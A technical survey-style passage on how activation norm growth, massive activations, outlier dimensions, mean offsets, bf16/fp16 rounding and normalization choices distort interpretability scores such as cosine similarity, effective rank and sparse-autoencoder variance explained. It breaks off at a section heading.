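# How activation scale, outlier dimensions, number formats and normalization distort comparisons between interpretability results

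## How activation size, outliers and rounding enter a measurement

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of it now concerns transformers, the networks behind large language models. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into an activation vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. It revises this vector layer by layer, then uses the result to predict the next token. Researchers record these vectors and look for structure in them, such as a direction that tracks whether a sentence is true, or a set of directions that each represent one concept. They summarise their findings as scores and compare the scores across layers, models and methods.

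A score computed from activations depends on their scale, numerical precision and preprocessing as well as on what they encode. Activation vectors are usually longer in late layers than in early ones. A few coordinates, or a few tokens, can have values thousands of times larger than the rest. Hardware rounds every value, more coarsely in some formats than in others. Researchers also often subtract an average or divide by a length before measuring, but they don't all do it the same way. Two layers can therefore get different scores even when they don't differ in what the researcher wanted to measure.

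### The residual stream and its growth

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector already there instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum, one vector per token, the *residual stream*. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In most current language models each block normalizes its input first, an arrangement that engineers call pre-norm:

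$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is a token's vector on entering block $i$, $F_i$ is what the block computes, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the activation norm, the vector's length. The norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$ is the root mean square (RMS), so RMSNorm divides a vector by its RMS. Trained models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and the older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates. With or without these extra steps, multiplying $x$ by ten doesn't change the block's input, because the factor cancels. The input depends only on the direction of the residual stream, so the stream's length can drift.

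It mostly drifts upwards. Adding an update $u$ changes the squared length to

$$\lVert x+u\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,x\cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2,$$

so even an update at right angles to the stream makes it longer. To hold the length steady, layers would have to write consistently against the stream's current direction. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that this is unlikely in a space with so many dimensions, and that early in training the updates tend to point along the stream instead. The original transformer normalized after the addition and so reset the length at every step. Pre-norm has no reset, and *Peri-LN* (2025) describes hidden states that can grow exponentially with depth under it.

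In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer. At this rate, a vector would leave the last layer about eight times as long as it entered the first ($1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$). The rate is steady from roughly layer 5 to layer 41, where the norm grows by a factor of almost 5. The opening token follows a different curve, and averages usually exclude it. Growth varies between models: *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 over the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. In some EleutherAI models, the norm falls over part of the depth.

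Nobody has fully explained why the growth is exponential. Some of it is built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow from layer to layer at about the same rate as the attention outputs. One guess is that the growth helps because blocks never receive the stream's true length, which makes it hard to cancel old information exactly, whereas writing new information slightly larger each time is enough to outweigh the old.

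As the residual stream grows, an addition of fixed size changes its direction less. An update of length 10, at right angles to a stream of length 100, turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the stream's length is 800, the same update turns it by 0.7 degrees. This holds whether the addition comes from a layer or from a researcher injecting noise.

### Three kinds of outlier

If every value in a layer grew by the same factor, one division per layer would undo it. Outliers are harder to correct for, partly because "outlier" can mean at least three different things.

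*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *massive activation* as a single value, at one token and in one dimension, that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. At one hidden layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and always at the opening token or the first full stop or line break. They hardly vary with the input. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. The model therefore needs massive activations to work, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

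Two years earlier, in *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had described a different phenomenon, *outlier dimensions*, which they found while trying to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. They defined an outlier dimension as one with values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, such values appear in every layer and at about 75% of positions. A sequence of 2,048 tokens then contains roughly 150,000 of them, all in the same six dimensions. These values are much smaller than 2,622, at most about 20 times the values in other dimensions, but the model still depends on them. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

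Sun and colleagues applied the Dettmers criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively. None of these dimensions held massive activations. A correction for massive activations may therefore leave outlier dimensions in place, and a correction for outlier dimensions may leave massive activations in place. These are only two models from one family, so the result doesn't establish that the two phenomena occur in separate dimensions in all transformers.

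The *mean offset* is a property of a layer's activations taken together. Average the vectors over many tokens and the result, $\mu$, is often far from zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure its severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension across tokens. They rescale each token's vector to a standard size before computing it. In GPT-2 $\gamma$ is below 1. In AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins, it is about 15: the part that all tokens share is fifteen times larger than the part that distinguishes them.

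A massive activation and an offset affect a measurement very differently. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, and one coordinate equals 2,600 at one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere. Its average is 2.6, but its variance is about 6,750. If the other 4,095 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variances add up to about 370, so the single coordinate accounts for 95% of the total variance. Subtracting the average vector barely changes that. If the coordinate instead equals 1,000 at every token, it has no variance, and subtracting the average removes it completely.

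The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most, and $w_1$ is its share of the total variance. In the massive-activation example, $w_1$ is about 0.95. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that when $w_1$ is this high, an autoencoder can score very well on variance explained while missing much of the variance outside PC1.

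The literature does not use these terms consistently. Delisle and Tan at one point describe massive activations as outlier dimensions, and Simon and colleagues call the source of the mean offset "dimension-level activation outliers". A reader has to check which tokens and dimensions a paper means before applying its result to another paper.

### Where the outliers come from

Massive activations have the best-documented origin, though researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks, which add the huge values in a single step. The values stay in the residual stream until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding the same amounts with the opposite sign. The opening token can attend only to itself, so it undergoes almost the same computation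 in every text. In the seven models probed, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first.

Their explanation assumes that the gate inside the feed-forward block passes its input on nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in one of six models. They trace the massive outputs to a single input channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is channel 894, whose value was 8.8 for the opening token of an example text and near 1 or below for the other tokens. When they tested this by feeding the block random vectors, it produced massive outputs if the largest value was moved into channel 894, but not if it was moved into other channels, such as 0 or 1742.

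Massive activations usually occur together with *attention sinks*, which are tokens, most often the first, that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. RMSNorm divides such a token's vector by its norm, which comes almost entirely from the massive values, so all the other coordinates shrink towards zero. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector every time, and attention heads can learn to use it as a default. But attention sinks can persist when the largest activations are much smaller. When Sun, Canziani and their co-authors trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization at the output of each block, its largest activation was 520, against 3,818 in the ordinary model, while their measure of attention sinks hardly changed (44.7% against 46.0%). *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes the opposite causal order, in which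 sinks concentrate the training gradients on the first token and massive activations grow to absorb that pressure. Someone measuring a trained model will find the same large values under either account.

Theory gives no reason to expect outlier dimensions. Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. No single coordinate should therefore be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested two possible causes, LayerNorm and floating-point rounding, in a 200-million-parameter model. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the model barely changed its loss, and models trained with rotations built in did as well as the baseline, which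 is evidence against rounding as the cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a bell curve, passed 100 under Adam and stayed at about 0 under gradient descent. That model is tiny, but there is also evidence at a larger scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, and that model lacked the usual outliers.

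In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the mean offset, which is the average activation vector, through the training of Qwen3-0.6B. It generally grew as training went on, and both attention and feed-forward blocks amplified it. Among the largest 0.1% of activation values in a deep layer late in training, the offset accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared value. The offset also lay almost exactly along the leading direction of the uncentered activations (cosine near 0.99), so a researcher who doesn't subtract it can easily mistake a constant for the main axis of variation.

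### The scores and the preprocessing steps

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, regardless of their lengths. It doesn't remove a shared offset, so if every vector contains the same large offset $\mu$, every pair looks similar.

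A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The usual kind is linear and predicts yes when $w\cdot x + b > 0$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Its accuracy is the fraction of new examples it classifies correctly. If all activations double, halving $w$ and keeping $b$ gives identical predictions, so the best achievable accuracy does not depend on scale. The accuracy reached in training may well depend on scale, because many training methods add a fixed penalty on large weights. A trained probe will also make errors on rescaled activations, because its threshold $b$ was fitted to the old scale.

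A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = f\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

Each learned direction is a *feature*, and the full set is the *dictionary*. The vector $z$ holds one number per feature, and $f$ sets most of them to zero. With ReLU, $f$ zeroes the negative numbers. In a TopK SAE, it also zeroes all but the $k$ largest. *L0* is the average number of features left active per token. ReLU SAEs typically train on the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ that pushes features towards zero. Doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ enforces less sparsity. TopK avoids this by fixing the number of active features.

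The usual score for an SAE is the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Variance explained is one minus FVU. *Content FVU* is FVU computed after projecting PC1 out of both the error and the centered activations. This projection multiplies each by $I - v_1v_1^{\top}$, where $v_1$ is the unit vector along PC1.

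Some code instead computes FVU by dividing each token's squared error by that token's own squared distance from the mean, then averaging over tokens. A researcher who posts as StefanHex has warned about the competing definitions and prefers dividing by the variance of the data. The two versions can differ greatly when a few tokens have very large activations, because those tokens dominate the ratio of averages but count the same as any other token in the average of ratios.

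Researchers may first transform the activations. *Centering* subtracts the average vector, $x-\mu$. *Per-token normalization* rescales each vector to a standard size, for instance $\sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. *Whitening* computes $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which gives every principal direction a variance of 1. This stops PC1 from dominating, but it also amplifies directions that had almost no variance, including noise.

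| Quantity | Effect of multiplying every activation by $c>0$ |
|---|---|
| Activation norm, RMS | scales by $c$ |
| Cosine similarity | none |
| Mean-offset severity $\gamma$, PC1 share $w_1$ | none |
| Squared reconstruction error | scales by $c^2$ if the reconstruction scales too |
| FVU, content FVU | none if the reconstruction scales too |
| SAE output (ReLU or TopK) | scales by $c$ only if someone rescales the biases as well |
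| L0 | none under TopK with enough positive inputs and rescaled biases; can change under a fixed penalty |
| Probe accuracy | none at best; can change under a fixed penalty, fixed noise or an old threshold |
| Centered activations | scale by $c$ |
| Per-token normalized or whitened activations | none |

If activations grew uniformly with depth and everything else scaled with them, most scores would not change. Scores are distorted when part of the set-up stays a fixed size, such as a penalty, a threshold or the amount of added noise. They are also distorted when some tokens or dimensions grow far more than others, and this unevenness makes rounding matter.

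### Number formats

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, each with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. An ordinary bf16 number, for example, has the value

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}.$$

More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours near 1,000 |
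|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 0.00006 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.5 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 4 |

According to *ZipServ* (2026), bf16 has become the de facto standard for running large language models. It keeps the range of fp32 in half the memory, but with fewer significant digits.

The last column follows from the number of mantissa bits. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the numbers in a format with $m$ mantissa bits are $2^{e-m}$ apart. Since 1,000 lies between $2^9 = 512$ and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the spacing there is $2^{9-7} = 4$ in bf16 and $2^{9-10} = 0.5$ in fp16. Adding 1 to 1,000 gives exactly 1,001 in fp16. In bf16 the nearest available numbers are 1,000 and 1,004, so the sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding any positive number up to 2 gives the same result.

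A residual stream adds many small outputs to a running total. At LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, 2,622, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 16 apart, while near the model's median value of 0.2 they are about 0.001 apart. A large mean can also cause rounding to remove small variations. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 across tokens. In bf16, about 95% of its values round to exactly 1,000. Centering those values afterwards yields zeros because rounding has already removed their variation.

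Rounding error hardly depends on scale when measured relative to the size of the number. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts the largest relative rounding error at $2^{-8}$ (about 0.4%) for bf16 and $2^{-11}$ for fp16, which is eight times smaller, as long as the values stay within fp16's range. But small errors can add up over a whole model. The same paper compares two standard, mathematically equivalent implementations of attention. In fp32, they agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit, the model's score for a candidate next token. In bf16, the largest difference per prompt averaged 2.08, and the top-scoring token changed on 8% of prompts.

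The largest finite number fp16 can represent is 65,504, and a result too large for the format becomes infinity. The largest activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000, about a quarter of that limit, and activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed the limit itself. Squaring can cause overflow at much smaller values. Since $256^2$ is 65,536, code that computes a norm in fp16 can overflow on a single coordinate of 256. Software for running transformers commonly switches to fp32 for the normalization step.

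### Four verdicts

A comparison *survives* correction for one of these effects if it keeps its direction and rough size when rerun, for example if a later layer still scores higher than an earlier one by about as much as before. It *shrinks* if the direction holds but the gap is much smaller, and it *fails* if the gap disappears or changes sign. Many published comparisons are *untested*, meaning that they have no corrected version, and some of these may be sound.

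## Cosine similarity and measured dimension across layers

The earliest well-documented case comes from Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three language models whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. For each layer, Ethayarajh drew random words from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarity between their vectors. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. Researchers call a departure from this evenness *anisotropy*, and Ethayarajh found it in almost every layer. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 by layer 12. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic with depth, with some exceptions.

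He then compared how much each layer's vectors depend on context. A word's *self-similarity* is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences, and a low value means context changes the vector a lot. Anisotropy inflates this score, so Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's random-pair average from it. The adjusted score fell with depth in all three models, nearly to zero in GPT-2's last layer. He concluded that upper layers represent words more context-specifically.

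### Which dimensions carry the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each dimension's average contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. If anisotropy were spread evenly across the dimensions, each would contribute about 0.13% of the average cosine. The table shows a highly anisotropic late layer of each model. Its last column gives the share of the variation in cosine across token pairs that the other 765 dimensions can explain.

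| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these outlier dimensions "rogue dimensions". The largest in XLNet's final layer averages 180, while the other dimensions average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

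A single large coordinate can make unrelated vectors have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two 768-dimensional vectors each have one coordinate fixed at 50 and 767 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product is about $50^2 = 2{,}500$, because the other products cancel on average. Each squared length is about $2{,}500 + 767 = 3{,}267$, so the cosine is about $2{,}500/3{,}267 \approx 0.77$. Without the fixed coordinate, it would be about 0.

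Subtracting the random-pair average, as Ethayarajh did, doesn't remove the outlier's effect on the score. In the same example, if two occurrences of one word have a cosine of 0.6 across the 767 ordinary coordinates, their full cosine is $(2{,}500 + 0.6\times 767)/3{,}267 \approx 0.91$, and subtracting the random-pair average of 0.77 leaves only 0.14. The adjusted score in this set-up is 0.6 times one minus the random-pair average, so an average of 0.98 would reduce it to 0.012. An outlier that grows with depth can therefore make words look more context-specific in later layers, even if their ordinary coordinates agree equally well in every layer.

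When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the top five dimensions, the average cosine never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of the four models and varied little between layers and models. Self-similarity was high at every depth, including the final layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh's comparison of layers and models by anisotropy therefore fails for GPT-2 and BERT, and the claim that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific also fails. They did not repeat the measurements on ELMo, so that part of the comparison is untested.

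### Standardizing each dimension

Deleting dimensions requires a decision about how many to delete. Standardization avoids it by giving every dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $i$ over a corpus. Standardization adjusts each dimension separately, so unlike whitening, it does not remove correlations between dimensions.

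Centering alone would be enough in the example above, because the large coordinate is constant. But if that coordinate were +50 for half the tokens and −50 for the other half, its mean would already be 0 and centering would change nothing. Every pair would have a cosine near 0.77 or −0.77, depending on whether the two tokens have the same sign in that coordinate. Dividing by the standard deviation would shrink the coordinate to ±1. The final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have this problem because their outlier dimensions vary a great deal. Subtracting the mean helped little in those layers, although it helped in most other cases.

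Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrected cosines against people's ratings of how similar two words are, using 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Raw cosines matched the ratings poorly in late layers, and earlier researchers had taken such results to mean that late layers lose general word meaning and specialise in the training task. Standardization improved the match in almost all layers, but not in early BERT layers. Late layers then matched the ratings as well as middle layers did, or better, so the lower raw scores of late layers don't show that they represent word meaning less well. Removing the top seven principal components also improved the match in many layers, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

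Outlier dimensions affect newer models too. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) covers nineteen text encoders and traces the gap between cosine and rank-based similarity to these dimensions. The average cosine similarity of random pairs is also still used, sometimes as a warning sign. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) computes it for each layer because raw cosine is unreliable in code language models.

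Some researchers think anisotropy is more than a nuisance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that it may reflect an implicit reduction in dimension that helps models generalise, and reports that training gradients align with some of the same directions. Evidence on whether models need their outlier dimensions is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single dimensions and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had little effect on predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. But in the larger models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, zeroing the outlier dimensions badly degraded the predictions.

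The layer comparison fails even when a model depends on an outlier dimension, because a coordinate can be essential to the computation but nearly useless for telling whether two words have similar meanings.

### The compression valley

A later group of comparisons asks how many dimensions a layer uses. Put the vectors of a text's tokens into a matrix $X$, one row per token, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how much of $X$ lies along each of its principal directions. The *matrix entropy* is

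$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

and the *effective rank* is $e^{H}$. If $X$ is spread equally over $n$ directions, the effective rank is $n$. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, reported that anisotropy follows a bell-shaped curve across the layers of decoders, the models that generate text from left to right, and is highest in the middle layers. In encoders such as BERT the curve was flat. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a corresponding dip in matrix entropy, which they call a "compression valley". The dip was strong in Pythia-410M, a small decoder from EleutherAI, and deeper in larger Pythia models, while BERT's entropy stayed high. They attributed it to left-to-right training, which they think leads a model to discard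 non-local detail in its middle layers. They also linked it to the finding that some middle layer usually beats the last one on 32 text-embedding tasks, by 2 to 16% on average.

Two results from Skean and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Middle layers also beat the last layer in BERT, which has no pronounced valley. And within each layer, entropy dropped sharply only after an output was added to the residual stream, while the normalized input to the attention block showed only mild compression. Normalization makes token vectors roughly equal in length, so this difference suggests that a few very long vectors cause the sharp drop.

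Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one long vector is enough. Let $M$ be the squared length of the opening token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The top direction's share is then at least

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R},$$

and as this share approaches 1, the entropy approaches 0. Suppose a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Their effective rank is 1,000, the highest possible. Add an opening token of length 1,000, at right angles to the rest, and $p_1$ is 0.999. The effective rank falls to about 1.015, although the ordinary tokens are as varied as before.

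The late recovery can also come from changes in vector length. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10 near the last layers, mostly because the other vectors grow. If the ordinary vectors in the example grow to length 100, the effective rank rises to about 720 even though no vector changes direction.

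Their measurements follow the theory closely. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, entropy fell at the layers where the opening token's norm rose sharply, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. To remove the massive activations in LLaMA3-8B, they deleted what the first feed-forward block adds to the opening token, which kept that token's norm within twice that of the others. Matrix entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in several steps. Deleting one step made the drop in entropy smaller, and deleting all of them eliminated it.

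### Artifact or mechanism

These results show what produces the valley, but there are two ways to interpret them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe that the compression is real and useful. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while attention sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine it for the next prediction. In support, they report that classifiers and embedding tasks do best with layers at 25 to 75% of the depth. If they are right, the ordinary tokens should also occupy fewer directions in the middle layers, and discarding the weakest directions there should do little harm.

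On the other reading, the score mainly reflects the length of one token's vector. Rescaling the token vectors or leaving out the first one when computing the score should then remove the valley, with no change to the model. The LLaMA3 experiment can't distinguish between the two readings, because deleting the massive activations also changes everything that later layers compute from them.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) compares different measurements of the same set of about 31,000 token vectors from Qwen3-0.6B, each with 1,024 dimensions. It computes the effective rank after centering, with and without per-token normalization. The test also includes RankMe, a related score that gives less weight to a single dominant direction because it uses the singular values without squaring them.

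| Score in Qwen3-0.6B | Layer 14 of 28 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, raw | 1.06 | 192.90 |
| Effective rank, normalized per token | 308.96 | 192.19 |
| RankMe, raw | 120.13 | 770.63 |
| RankMe, normalized per token | 718.24 | 765.11 |

In the raw data, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14. After normalization, the middle layer had a higher effective rank than the last one, so the raw comparison does not hold by that measure. By RankMe, the gap between the two layers shrinks from sixfold to about 6%. Normalization barely changes the last layer's figures because Wang took its vectors after the model's own final normalization. A raw comparison between the middle and the end of a network can therefore compare unnormalized vectors with normalized ones.

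Per-token normalization brings the vectors closer to what the next block receives. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that only their direction reaches that block. The model still needs its massive activations, but Sun and colleagues found that they hardly vary with the text.

Wang's test covers two layers of one small model, but other work is consistent with its result. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) represented each 20-token passage by its last token only, which excluded the opening token. They estimated dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, a method that also works for curved surfaces. In five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, dimension peaked in the interior layers, but it stayed low in all layers when they shuffled the words. This measure differs from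 effective rank, so the peak doesn't directly refute the valley in effective rank, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the representations.

The two kinds of estimate can contradict each other. A flat space that contains a curved surface must have at least as many dimensions as the surface. Yet in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), the participation ratio, another score computed from the spread of variance, was lower than the estimate for the curved surface. The researchers reported the ratio but declined to interpret it. Scores of this kind measure how evenly variance is spread, not how many dimensions a layer uses.

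Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts how many principal components it takes to explain 50 to 90% of the variance. One or two were enough in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reached about 8,000. Llama-3-8B, where recorded activations were at most 30 to 40, required hundreds at every depth. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a large drop in dimension partway through a Llama 3 model of the same size, most likely because only their data included the opening token.

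*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) provides the best evidence for a real bottleneck. For multiple-choice prompts in 14 models, Eliasof subtracted each prompt's average vector and computed the effective rank of the covariance between its tokens. The lowest value fell at an interior layer in 99.97% of 19,880 cases. Rescaling the centered vectors to equal length reduced that share to 91% and made the later rise in effective rank smaller.

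That version does not rule out an effect from the opening token, because it centers the vectors before normalizing them. If the first vector in a 100-token prompt has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, subtracting the average gives every ordinary token a component of length 10 pointing away from the first token. Two ordinary tokens that started at right angles now have a cosine of 0.99. Normalizing afterwards preserves that cosine, so the prompt still looks almost one-dimensional. Normalizing before centering would avoid the problem.

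Eliasof also intervened on two of the models. Keeping only the strongest quarter of the token directions at the bottleneck lowered answer accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Eliasof takes this drop as evidence that the compressed region helps the model compare answers. But the drop also means the discarded directions held information the model needed, which would be unexpected if the vectors had literally collapsed. When Eliasof copied in the vectors of a substitute answer at the bottleneck, the model switched to that answer in about one case in ten, so the ordinary tokens must still have differed in ways that affected its answers.

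No one has tested whether the bottleneck in the 14 models remains after normalizing the tokens before centering or leaving out the first token. The advantage of middle layers on embedding tasks is a separate comparison that doesn't rely on entropy. It hasn't been tested with standardized vectors, which matters because clustering and reranking tasks depend on distances between vectors.

Researchers already use the raw scores to make decisions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) proposes a network whose width changes with depth, and cites near-zero entropy in the middle of an ordinary model as evidence that its representations have collapsed. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses raw entropy to choose layers in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's first layer also scored high, so the paper requires the chosen layer to come after the midpoint. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction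 from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10 of the genomic model Evo, just before effective rank drops, partly because of that drop. It also cites numerical stability in bf16 and earlier evidence that middle layers transfer well to new tasks, which don't depend on how rank is measured.

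## Variance explained by sparse autoencoders in ten language models

A direction that reduces effective rank to nearly 1 can also inflate the variance an SAE explains. Delisle and Tan measured this inflation in ten language models and one vision model. It matters whenever someone ranks SAEs trained on several models or layers by variance explained.

### Splitting the score along PC1

Let $e = x-\hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error and $v_1$ the unit vector along PC1. The matrix $P = v_1v_1^{\top}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along PC1, and $Q = I - P$ keeps the rest. These parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add:

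$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert Qe\rVert^2$$

Call the total variance $V$. PC1 holds $w_1V$ of it, and the other directions hold $(1-w_1)V$. Dividing each error by the variance in its own directions gives two separate scores, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}$ and content FVU. The errors are therefore $w_1V\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}$ and $(1-w_1)V\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$, and dividing their sum by $V$ gives

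$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}.$$

Total FVU is a weighted average whose weights come from the activations, not from the SAE. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

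They call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. It is 2 when PC1 holds half the variance, 10 when it holds 90%, and 1,000 when it holds 99.9%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every language model they checked.

This correction can reverse the ranking of models with different values of $w_1$. Suppose model A has $w_1 = 0.99$ and a total FVU of 0.5%, while model B has $w_1 = 0.5$ and a total FVU of 5%. If both SAEs reconstruct PC1 exactly, content FVU is $0.5\%/0.01 = 50\%$ for A and $5\%/0.5 = 10\%$ for B. Model A's SAE explains more of the total variance, 99.5% against 95%, but leaves half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

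### The models ranked by each score

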